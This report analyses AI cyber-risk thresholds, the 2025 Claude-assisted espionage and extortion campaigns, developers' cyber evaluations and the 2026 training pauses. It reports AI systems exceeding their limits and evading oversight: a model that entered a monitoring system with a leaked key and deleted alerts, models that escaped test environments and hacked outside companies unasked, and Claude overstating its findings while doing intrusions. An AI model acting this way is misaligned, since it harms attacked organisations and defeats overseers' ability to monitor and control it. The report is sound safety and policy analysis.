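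Anthropic's public summary first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. That pace does not prove that Claude was working autonomously, although the full report treats it as proof. Sixty instances of Claude that each made one request every 20 seconds would together make three per second. Such a rate shows that nobody was typing the requests by hand, but it does not show who made the important decisions, and ordinary scanning software can work as fast without any AI.

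Anthropic and its critics largely agree that the campaign's techniques were not new. Beaumont described them as "off-the-shelf", and Graham testified that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new ones. They disagree about how much the lack of novelty matters. Graham emphasised speed and scale, while Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked whether those advantages were large enough to make attackers prefer language models to other kinds of automation. The only part of the triggers that depends on novelty is the route to OpenAI's Critical level that requires a novel attack strategy.

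The attribution to China rests partly on evidence that Anthropic has not released. Klein and Graham said that the group's infrastructure and targets resembled those of earlier Chinese operations. The operators also worked roughly from nine to six, took lunch breaks, and stopped for weekends and Chinese holidays. Working hours alone would be weak evidence, since Singapore and Western Australia share China's time zone. The holidays narrow the possibilities, but hackers can imitate both just as easily. Saade thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American product when they could build something in-house, and suggested that they had wanted to be seen. Graham said they chose Claude because it was the most advanced technology available.

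China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, according to an anonymous Japanese website, 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう. The attribution has little effect on the thresholds, because a model that can carry out most of an intrusion for a Chinese agency could do the same for anyone else who built an equally good scaffold.

### Later evidence

Graham testified under oath, which gives his account more weight than a company blog post, but he was an Anthropic employee reporting Anthropic's findings. The other witnesses and several members of Congress treated the report as established fact without adding evidence. One member called the campaign an attack on "our country", although Graham's written statement described the targets as foreign governments and global companies.

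MITRE's widely used public catalogue of hacking techniques also lists the campaign, under the title *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. MITRE attributes it to a "likely China nexus" group. The entry follows Anthropic's account closely and cites the same reference for every technique, so it does not appear to be independent confirmation.

The evidence that such an attack was feasible is stronger. Earlier in 2025, CyberScoop reported, New York University researchers had used a public version of ChatGPT in a similar scaffold to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. At the congressional hearing, Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, cited a Stanford test in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network, and 82 percent of the flaws it reported were valid. These results make Anthropic's account more believable but don't confirm any of its details.

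Ten months later Anthropic published another report, on misuse it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), AI executed or orchestrated most of the operations in it, and people often acted as overseers. This time Anthropic included indicators of compromise. In *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Martin (2026) writes that security experts largely praised the report, which describes a Russia-linked group that targeted more than 20 government, diplomatic and defence organisations.

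If the newer report is right, the division of labour in the 2025 campaign was an early example of a common pattern. It was also possible with ordinary products. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that none of the newer hacking cases involved its most capable models. However, the cases were selected from the most notable ones, so they are a poor guide to how often attackers work this way.

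It therefore seems reasonable to accept that the campaign took place and that Claude did most of the hands-on work, and to treat the 80 to 90 percent figure as one company's estimate. The verdicts below would be the same if the true figure were 70 percent.

### How much damage?

The extortion case is the only one with published dollar figures. If all 17 organisations had each paid a $500,000 demand, the criminal would have collected $8.5 million. At $75,000 each, the total would have been about $1.3 million. These totals are illustrative, because Anthropic said the operation had potentially affected at least 17 organisations, some demands exceeded $500,000, and there is no public evidence that anyone paid.

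OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. The $8.5 million in ransoms is less than a ten-thousandth of even $100 billion. Victims also have to pay for investigations, repairs and perhaps lawsuits, but if those costs had been nine times the ransoms, the total would have been $85 million, still less than a thousandth of $100 billion.

The gap could narrow if many people did the same thing. A thousand criminals who each found 17 victims a month and collected $500,000 from each victim would take in about $100 billion in a year. That total is unrealistically high, because many victims would refuse to pay and defenders would respond. Still, it shows why a company might base a threshold on whether a model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, as OpenAI did with its High threshold, instead of waiting for one enormous loss.

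The IDAIS scientists set no figure for "serious" losses, so $8.5 million might count. Half a million dollars is a serious loss for a small hospital or a church, though not for a large bank. It is unclear whether the scientists meant losses to each victim, in total or to society. But both dollar figures are demands, so neither measures any of these kinds of loss.

### Do stolen secrets count?

The espionage campaign caused no reported financial loss, so it can meet the harm condition only if stolen secrets count as "equivalent harm". The argument for counting them is simple. Suppose a chemical company spends $300 million developing a manufacturing process, and spies copy the plans. If a foreign competitor uses them to take $50 million a year in sales, the company has suffered a serious loss, even though no money was stolen. A stolen government secret might endanger people's lives, which most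 readers would consider at least as bad.

The loss is hard to measure because the company still has its process after the theft. If the competitor never manages to use the plans, the loss may be close to zero, and it could take ten years to find out. States have also spied on one another for centuries, so if every successful theft of secrets counted as serious financial loss, the harm condition would exclude very little.

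"Equivalent" is probably best read as referring to the size of the harm, so secrets can count if their theft does enough damage. If so, outsiders cannot tell whether the espionage campaign qualifies. Anthropic says that Claude extracted proprietary information from a technology company, and passwords and sensitive operational data from other victims, but it has not said what the information was worth, and the victims may not know either.

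The data stolen in the extortion case included patients' records, social security numbers and defence documents subject to US export controls. Publishing a patient's medical history can harm the patient, and ransom figures don't include that harm.

### The verdicts

No company's cyber threshold applied to Claude at the time, so the table gives the verdicts that would follow from applying each threshold's wording to these cases.

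| Trigger and element | Extortion case (GTG-2002) | Espionage campaign (GTG-1002) |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS: executes cyberattacks | Met, with a person directing | Met |
| IDAIS: autonomously | Probably not met | Met for the work, not for the decisions |
| IDAIS: serious financial losses | Demands only, no known payments | None reported |
| IDAIS: equivalent harm | Possible, from private records | Possible, but of unknown size |
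| OpenAI High: automates operations or exploitation | Arguable | Probably met |
| OpenAI Critical: zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems | Not shown | Not shown |
| OpenAI Critical: novel attack from a high-level goal | Not met | Not met |
| Meta Cyber 1: fully automated takeover | Not met | Not met on a strict reading |
| Meta Cyber 1: network with best-practice protection | Unknown | Unknown |
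| Meta Cyber 2: zero-days in popular, well-secured software | Not shown | Not shown |
| Meta: this model uniquely enables the scenario | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Neither case alone clearly meets every part of the IDAIS red line. The extortion case is more clearly linked to money, while Claude acted more autonomously in the espionage campaign. But the red line concerns what a system can do, so it is reasonable to ask whether Claude could have combined the two.

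Combining results from different systems was a weak argument that the defensive tools of 2025 could also write exploits, but it is stronger here because both groups used the same product within a few months of each other. A thief who has copied a company's data also needs no further hacking to demand money for it, and Claude had shown that it could set the price and write the ransom note. It seems that by September 2025 someone could easily have run an extortion campaign through the spies' scaffold, with a person approving a few steps.

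This is the strongest argument that an AI system had crossed the IDAIS red line by the end of 2025. Someone could still reject it by requiring actual losses or by reading "autonomously" as excluding any human approval. Both positions are defensible, but requiring losses is harder to reconcile with the purpose of a red line, which is to stop such a system before it causes them.

The espionage campaign is stronger evidence for OpenAI's High level than XBOW's bug reports are. In Anthropic's example, Claude found a flaw in a live target, wrote an exploit for it and used the exploit to get in, so the flaw was plainly useful to an attacker. If Graham's estimate is roughly right, Claude also removed a bottleneck by letting one operator do the work of ten people.

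The threshold is about what the model makes possible. Most criminals do not have ten skilled colleagues, so the model could remove a bottleneck for them even if a state agency could easily have found ten people and so faced none. A sceptic could also object, less convincingly, that the human approval means the process was not automated. OpenAI later explained that High includes meaningful help with complex intrusions, which would make it even easier to argue that the model met the threshold.

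**OpenAI's Critical level.** The campaign does not meet one of the two criteria for Critical because its methods were not novel, as Graham testified. The other criterion requires zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems. Anthropic says that Claude discovered vulnerabilities but does not say whether any were unknown to the software's makers. The flaw in its example could have been a mistake in one organisation's website. Even if some of the flaws were zero-days, a handful of intrusions seems too few to count as "many".

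The reports also do not establish whether the targets were hardened. As with XBOW's targets, being well known is weak evidence of good defences. Coates cited Verizon research which found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 percent of the vulnerabilities in devices at the edge of their networks, and that fixes took a median of 32 days. Most of the 30 targets kept the attackers out, so the ones they breached may have had the weakest defences.

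Meta's Cyber 1 outcome would require evidence that a victim's network was fully patched and protected by multi-factor authentication, and Anthropic has published nothing on either point. It would also require a complete takeover. Copying a database and creating a hidden account is a serious breach, but not necessarily control of a whole corporate network. Meta also describes a fully automated attack, whereas this one involved human approvals.

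Meta's requirement that a model "uniquely enable" the scenario would probably exclude the campaign even if all those facts were known. If a team of about ten people could have done the same work, a state agency could have carried out the attack without Claude. Graham also told Congress that many other models could soon conduct such an attack. That prospect makes the problem more urgent for legislators, but it also makes each model less likely to reach Meta's threshold.

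**Google DeepMind's cost test.** The campaign also comes close to the threshold Google DeepMind used at the time, a cut in the cost or resources of a high-impact attack to a tenth or less. Replacing a team of ten with one operator would cut labour by about the required 90 percent. But the group also had to pay for the scaffold, the accounts and the network that hid its location, so the total saving was probably smaller. Stealing secrets also may not have counted as a high-impact attack. Google replaced this test with its expected-harm threshold on 22 September 2025, while Anthropic was still investigating the campaign.

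## How developers decided whether a threshold was reached

The espionage campaign of September 2025 probably met the wording of OpenAI's High threshold, but OpenAI did not treat any of its own models as High in cybersecurity until February 2026. Part of the reason is that developers classify their models by testing them, usually before a release, rather than by comparing attacks in the news with their thresholds. A few people inside the company then judge what the test results mean.

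### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires it to test every frontier model it plans to release and any agent much more capable than earlier ones, even if only its own staff will use that agent. An existing model may need new tests if OpenAI changes the conditions of use, such as by publishing its weights.

OpenAI first runs automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical. Suppose this score is 60 percent on a set of hacking tasks, and a new model gets 64. OpenAI's staff send the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report with the result and anything that might make it misleading. The group can conclude that the model has reached High or Critical and recommend safeguards. If it thinks the score is not enough evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as an attempt by human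 experts to draw out dangerous abilities, or tests by an outside laboratory. If the model had scored 50, the group could have ended its review without a deep dive.

No score binds the group. OpenAI's leadership, which has the final say, also appoints the group's members for one-year terms.

The group can count an incident as evidence, any employee can raise a concern, and the group can speed up its review if a risk of severe harm develops quickly. OpenAI also promises to reassess its tests when people find better ways to get results from models, and the spies' scaffold was arguably such a method. But in each case somebody at OpenAI has to decide that the incident matters. The framework does not require the company to retest anything because a competitor's model was used in a break-in.

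If another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own. To do so, it must announce the change, stay stricter than the other developer, and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the April 2025 version, predicts that OpenAI's leadership will do what it wants and that neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board would successfully object. This is hard to check, because outsiders rarely learn about disagreements that the leadership won. The commentary also points out that OpenAI brings in outside testers only when it thinks a release warrants them.

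### Google's alert thresholds

Google uses "early warning evaluations", which have alert thresholds below the critical capability level. The gap should be wide enough that a model cannot reach the critical level unnoticed before the next assessment. For example, if a model at the critical level would score 80, and scores rise by about 10 points between assessments, the alert should go off at 70 or lower. If progress speeds up, Google can move the alert threshold or test more often.

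When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's experts assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The alert is a useful warning but does not require a halt. If the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may consist only of more testing. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level.

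Google also considers what happens after a release, including how often people have misused similar models. But like OpenAI, it normally does a new assessment after building a new model or substantially improving an old one.

Outsiders have to rely on the system cards or model cards that companies publish with their models to describe the tests and safeguards. The cards vary in quality. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a commentary on one of OpenAI's cards, says Google obscured many key results in its card for Gemini 3.

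### What a capture-the-flag task leaves out

The most common cyber test is the capture-the-flag task, a hacking puzzle in which the organiser hides a short piece of text, called the flag, where a player can reach it only by exploiting a flaw. An organiser could make a task out of Ferry by running the unpatched version on a test machine and putting the flag in a file there. An agent solves the task by taking control of the server and reading out the flag.

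This is a fair test of whether the agent can exploit Ferry, but the agent knows that the machine has a flaw and that the task has a solution. It does not have to find the insurer's one forgotten server, try the administrator's password on other machines, or copy the customer records without setting off an alarm. In its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI acknowledged that its tasks follow scripted paths and leave out phishing, concealment and adapting to defenders. Anthropic has also entered Claude in hacking competitions. Some such competitions have teams defend networks against live human attackers, but these mostly test defence.

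OpenAI uses two other tests to fill some of the gaps:

- **CVE-Bench** contains real flaws in web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 tasks without giving the model the application's code or a description of the flaw. Its experts consider these flaws fairly straightforward.
- **The cyber range** is a set of simulated networks in which the model gets a goal and has to combine several steps to reach it, such as stealing a password and moving to another machine.

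Scoring rules strongly affect the results. For capture-the-flag tasks, OpenAI measures whether the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. A model with only a 10 percent chance per attempt would succeed at least once about 72 percent of the time. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI measures success on a single attempt to test whether the model is consistent. An attack with five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success and no retries, would succeed only about a third of the time.

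### OpenAI's scores

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the capture-the-flag score rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. GPT-5-Codex, released between them, scored 50 percent. Part of the increase from 50 to 76 percent came from compaction, which lets a model continue a long task after filling its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once.

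The table gives the results of the other two tests for OpenAI's Codex models, including later ones from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cyber range scenarios passed | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 53% | 2 of 4 | Not High |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 80% | 6 of 8 | Not High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 87% | 8 of 15 | Not High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 90% | 12 of 15 | Treated as High |

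The range scores are not directly comparable because OpenAI kept adding harder scenarios. On the 15 scenarios OpenAI used in February 2026, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 9, slightly more than its successor. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 trials, so a pass is little evidence of consistency.

### What the tests of Claude predicted

The tests and the incidents overlapped throughout 2025:

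| Period | Tests and decisions | Incidents and finds |
|---|---|---|
| April–May | OpenAI introduces its cyber range with o3 | Heelan finds a Linux kernel flaw with o3 |
| June–July | Anthropic publishes detailed cyber tests of Claude 4 | Anthropic identifies the extortion case |
| August–September | GPT-5 scores 27 percent on capture-the-flag tasks | Anthropic detects the espionage campaign |
| November | OpenAI judges GPT-5.1-Codex-Max not High | Anthropic publishes its report on the campaign |

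It is not certain which model the spies used. In its report on the campaign, Anthropic named the product, Claude Code, but not the version of Claude. In a later report, Anthropic (2026) did list the model families that attackers had misused. The most likely candidates are Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, or the updated Opus 4.1, from August.

If the model was one of the first two, Anthropic had probably tested it for multi-stage intrusion before release. The Claude 4 system card has separate sections on network tasks and on network tasks with a "cyber harness", a scaffold for hacking. *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4*, published on 15 July 2025, describes tests that Anthropic ran with Pattern Labs, a testing company now called Irregular. The tests ranged from single capture-the-flag tasks to simulations of complex networks.

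Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 25. These scores suggested that either model could help a hacker considerably. But the totals combine network attacks with cryptography puzzles and other tasks, so nobody could have used them to predict how many of 30 organisations a group of spies would break into.

Trends in test scores gave a better warning. Anthropic said in November 2025 that its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. It had expected attackers to use them more, but the speed and scale of that use surprised it. Such trends cannot predict when a well-funded group will decide to build a good scaffold, the software that directs a model through an attack.

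Even a more precise prediction would not have triggered anything automatically, because Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Opus 4 got stricter safeguards than earlier models, but Anthropic's *System card* (2025) bases that decision on tests about biological and other weapons.

Anthropic's cyber testing was also fairly new. The company dates its start to February 2025, when it gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. The security company Irregular mentions assessing the older Claude 3 and 3.5 jointly with Anthropic, so this date may refer only to tests that Anthropic ran itself.

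### The same model in a better scaffold

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured how much a scaffold can affect a model's performance. They built Incalmo, a toolkit that translates a model's plan of attack into the commands needed to carry it out. Language models failed almost completely without Incalmo, but with it they took over 5 of 10 test networks fully and another 4 partly.

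OpenAI's results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seem to show a milder version of this effect. OpenAI let the model use up to 10 context windows and saw large improvements. Irregular, which tested the same model with little use of compaction, found it no better than GPT-5 and perhaps slightly worse. It solved none of Irregular's 6 hard challenges, whereas GPT-5 had solved 1. OpenAI and Irregular used different tasks, so compaction may not explain the whole disagreement, but OpenAI said that a scaffold that fully used it could have raised Irregular's scores.

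OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, using the best available scaffolds, and treats any result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The commentary on the framework objects that a developer needs an upper bound to decide whether a model is safe, and suggests adding a safety buffer for what attackers might achieve with better methods. This seems right, since the spies could spend weeks improving a scaffold for one purpose, while a testing company may have only a short time with each new model. Google's alert thresholds provide such a buffer, although Google describes it mainly as protection against progress between assessments.

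The spies' system also included people. An agent that invents a password and wastes an hour on it may fail a test of autonomy, but in the espionage campaign a person could notice the mistake during a short review and send Claude back to work.

### From "not High" to "cannot rule out"

In November 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach the High threshold. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid detection. The system card lists the model's inconsistency on CVE-Bench as a shortcoming. OpenAI wrote that even occasional mistakes, if they form a consistent pattern, are incompatible with attacks on the scale that defines High.

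By that standard, Claude would probably not have been High in September 2025 either, since it frequently overstated its findings. Yet it did most of the work in an espionage campaign that broke into several organisations. The threshold's wording requires a model to remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, and a model can do that while making mistakes that a supervisor quickly corrects. OpenAI could reply that it was looking at incidents with severe harm, and nobody has shown that this campaign caused any. That is a reasonable basis for choosing tests, but it makes the standard for High stricter than the published wording.

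The group seems to have had some doubts about its methods. It recommended harder tests and outside testing that makes better use of the model's abilities. It also suggested exploring other ways to evaluate cyber harm besides the two routes in the framework.

OpenAI's tests also could not establish that a model was High. The simulated networks lacked the monitoring and defences of a hardened target, so OpenAI called excellent results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient". But according to the commentary on the system card, a model that excels at every test should count as at least High, and a company that disagrees needs a harder test. Otherwise, a company could keep finding reasons to discount a passing score.

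OpenAI warned on 10 December 2025 that it was planning as though each new model could reach High, but it did not automatically classify new models at that level. It described GPT-5.2-Codex as "very capable" in cybersecurity but not High.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI still described passing them as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, but treated the model as High as a precaution. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a stronger claim, calling the model the company's first that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

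OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench tasks three times each, or 102 attempts, so the rise from 87 to 90 percent amounts to about three more successes. If this test was what had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High, chance could explain why GPT-5.3-Codex was classified differently. The cyber range provides better evidence of progress. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex identified without being told that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, reverse-engineered it and used a flaw in it to take control.

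In another scenario, the model set off so many alerts that the test stopped it from finishing. It then found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed this mistake, the model failed the scenario, so it had not shown that it could evade the intended defences.

Irregular's results were also mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86 percent of its attempts at simulated network attacks but solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a newer test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. Someone who required proof could therefore have argued against rating the model High.

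OpenAI's precaution was sensible, because wrongly rating a model High does much less harm than missing one that is. The company could still release GPT-5.3-Codex with extra monitoring, and logged-in users had access to its advanced cyber abilities by default. People who often used it for risky security work had to verify their identity. Applying the same standard to Critical would be much more disruptive, because the framework calls for a halt at that threshold.

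### Network attacks in the UK's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. It began by questioning models in a chat, then added capture-the-flag tasks and later cyber ranges for multi-step attacks. The best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks about two years before the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

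Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks and found and exploited flaws without human help. The institute estimated that this work would take professionals days. Its staff had told the model to attack and given it access to the networks, so the results are evidence of what it could do when asked. They don't show what it would do by itself or how well it would do against a hardened target.

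These tests resemble the complete attacks described in several of the triggers much more closely than capture-the-flag tasks do. The institute has no model of its own to sell, and it can publish its findings and warn a developer. But like other outside experts, it has no vote under the companies' frameworks.

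## What counts as a halt: the pauses of 2026 compared

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, and journalists called these pauses anything from a slowdown to a full halt. The pauses differ in who stopped, which work stopped, how long it stopped, and what ended the pause.

A halt can apply to training, internal use or release. Training has stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. In reinforcement learning (RL), it practises tasks, and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. A company can stop one stage and continue the other. Stopping either one does not affect models already on sale, so a training pause in September 2025 would not have cut off the spies who were using Claude.

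The length of a pause means little unless we know what the company would otherwise have done. Interrupting a training run for ten days delays it by ten days, but postponing a run by ten days changes nothing if the chips for it have not arrived. Outsiders can seldom tell which has happened. It also matters whether a pause ends on a fixed date or when some condition is met, because somebody has to judge whether the condition has been met.

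A halt here means that a developer stops training, using or releasing a model when it would otherwise have continued, and does not resume until a set date or until a condition is met. Banning an account is not a halt, because everyone else can still use the model. Adding a safeguard is not a halt either, unless work stops while engineers build it. Restricting access is a borderline case, because it halts the release only for the excluded customers.

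### The responses of 2024 and 2025

Companies and software maintainers responded to the episodes of those years in several ways:

- Maintainers patched flaws that AI systems had found.
- Anthropic banned the spies' accounts and alerted victims and the authorities.
- Anthropic also improved its classifiers, programs that flag suspicious requests to Claude.
- OpenAI worked on safeguards for models at the High level.

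None of this stopped training or release. The closest to an exception was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with stricter safeguards, but it did not adopt them on cyber grounds. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in the same month that Anthropic described the espionage campaign, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about three months later. No developer is known to have announced a halt on cyber grounds in either year, though a company may have delayed a model privately.

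### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners and open-source developers. This went further than anything in 2025 because the company temporarily gave up ordinary sales of its strongest model.

It was still more a restriction on access than a halt, because it limited who could use a finished model but did not stop Anthropic from training the next one. It resembles the access limits that Anthropic had promised to consider in its 2025 policy. The IDAIS red line is much stricter, since it would forbid anyone from developing a system that crosses it, even for a few trusted users.

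### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI came closer to a halt that August. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. The next day, it announced this conclusion and stricter security controls in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The controls included isolated test environments, limits on network access, stronger protection for the model's files, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these controls.

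Park overstated what happened in a commentary on the news site Forkast, which said that OpenAI had "halted internal development" and shelved the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) more accurately describes a slowdown. Eleven days later, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some training and evaluation of Astra met the new requirements, while "a significant number of workloads" remained paused. Safety and alignment work was to move first to the new, more secure systems.

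On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is much stronger than anything from 2025. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and combined them into an exploit. When the browser opened a prepared file, the exploit broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. In a separate test on 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, it found and used two zero-days that were not part of the exercise.

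That is impressive, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many hardened real-world critical systems", as the threshold requires. OpenAI may have had further evidence that it did not publish. It also summarized the threshold too loosely. The framework requires a model to work "without human intervention", whereas OpenAI described Astra as working "without a person guiding each step". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes an OpenAI vice president using the same phrase. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did not guide each step either, so Claude would have met this looser autonomy condition a year earlier, though not the rest of the threshold.

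OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

### Did OpenAI follow its halt clause?

The clause requires OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified a standard for safeguards at that level. Whether OpenAI complied depends on when Astra counted as Critical and when OpenAI specified the standard.

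The clause took effect on 7 August if OpenAI's approach to the High level also applies to Critical. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without waiting for proof, because it could not rule that level out. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, presents such caution as something the company had already practised. OpenAI would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that Astra counted as Critical only from 1 September, by which time it considered its safeguards sufficient, and that no halt was ever due.

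OpenAI also announced the stricter controls on that date. If those controls were the missing standard, the halt ended as soon as it began. From then on, the framework would have required only adequate safeguards during development, so OpenAI would have had to pause the work that fell short but could continue the rest.

The standard does not seem to have been finished. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that since the Hugging Face incident, a break-in by its own models in July, it had been defining stronger security requirements and starting to put them into practice. It was still holding back its largest planned RL run, and it later said it had used the delay to set higher safety and security standards for the run. On a strict reading, all further development of Astra should have stopped until those requirements were complete, but some of it continued.

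The looser reading has a sensible purpose, since work in a secure, monitored environment is less dangerous than work outside one, and the largest run was delayed. But it would leave the clause with very little force, because a company could avoid a halt by publishing a list of controls on the day it discovered the problem. OpenAI seems to have respected much of the clause's purpose without following its plain wording.

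It is also hard to tell what would have failed the Critical standard. OpenAI said its safeguards had to "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra against hardened systems, and had to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests where people or programs tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve therefore got past this layer of safeguards, though there were others behind it. OpenAI did not give a minimum refusal rate for meeting the standard.

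OpenAI had hoped to update the framework before a model reached Critical, but it did not. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, and it judged Astra by the old wording two weeks later.

No revised Critical standard appears to have followed by early December. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. That would be stricter than the halt clause in one respect, since it would apply to every such run and not only to models at a certain threshold. OpenAI called its guidelines initial and was still working on a framework to codify them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model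 moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also kept developing models for cyber work, and its *Safety* news page lists a product called GPT-6 Cyber, dated 5 November.

### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI's longest and broadest stops had more to do with what its models had done than with the Critical threshold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 some of them broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Nobody had asked them to attack these companies. Astra was not involved, and since it was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, the models responsible had no such rating.

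OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited and more secure way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused RL training of its latest models intended for release for two weeks. The largest RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold longer.

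In August, OpenAI attributed this slowdown to both the incident and the Astra findings. In September, it described the two-week pause as a response to the incident. It gave no dates for the pause, so the pause may have been over, or nearly over, when the Astra results came in. If so, the threshold caused even less of the stopping than the August account suggests.

OpenAI responded more broadly to the second incident, though it was smaller. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says RL training and internal use resumed on 1 October. The reference to internal use suggests that customers could keep using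 released models throughout.

OpenAI used those days to have teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from their restricted environments and reached the internet. OpenAI decided to keep frontier training off the live internet from then on. The September pause is the clearest halt of the year because OpenAI stopped training that was already under way and resumed only after fixing the weaknesses the agents had found.

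Anthropic's response to its own incidents was narrower. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In August it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. Stopping evaluations removes an immediate danger, but the company also learns less about what its models can do, which makes this an odd kind of halt if training continues.

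A plausible reason the incident pauses were so broad is that an escape exposes a weakness many training runs may share, and until engineers know which ones, the safest course is to stop them all. When a company instead finds that one model has reached a threshold, it can sort that model's work into safe and unsafe parts, as OpenAI did with Astra. The halt clause concerns what a model can do, so neither escape triggered it automatically.

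### Delays without an incident

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to make the model's files more secure and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale.

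He considered six weeks substantial because leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects, which makes it less likely that the company was giving a flattering explanation for an ordinary scheduling problem.

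Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) reports that the delay could last beyond January if Anthropic's safeguards do not improve enough. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier model may help develop its successors. This wait blocks one internal use of the model and ends after 14 days, even if no reassuring evidence has emerged.

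OpenAI was also holding back a finished model. In November it cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it withholds when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

The table compares the stops for which the companies described a condition for resuming.

| Stop | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Incident, perhaps also the threshold |
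| OpenAI, largest RL run | One run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place | Incident and threshold |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra work that failed the new controls | Varied | Each piece of work meets the controls | Threshold |
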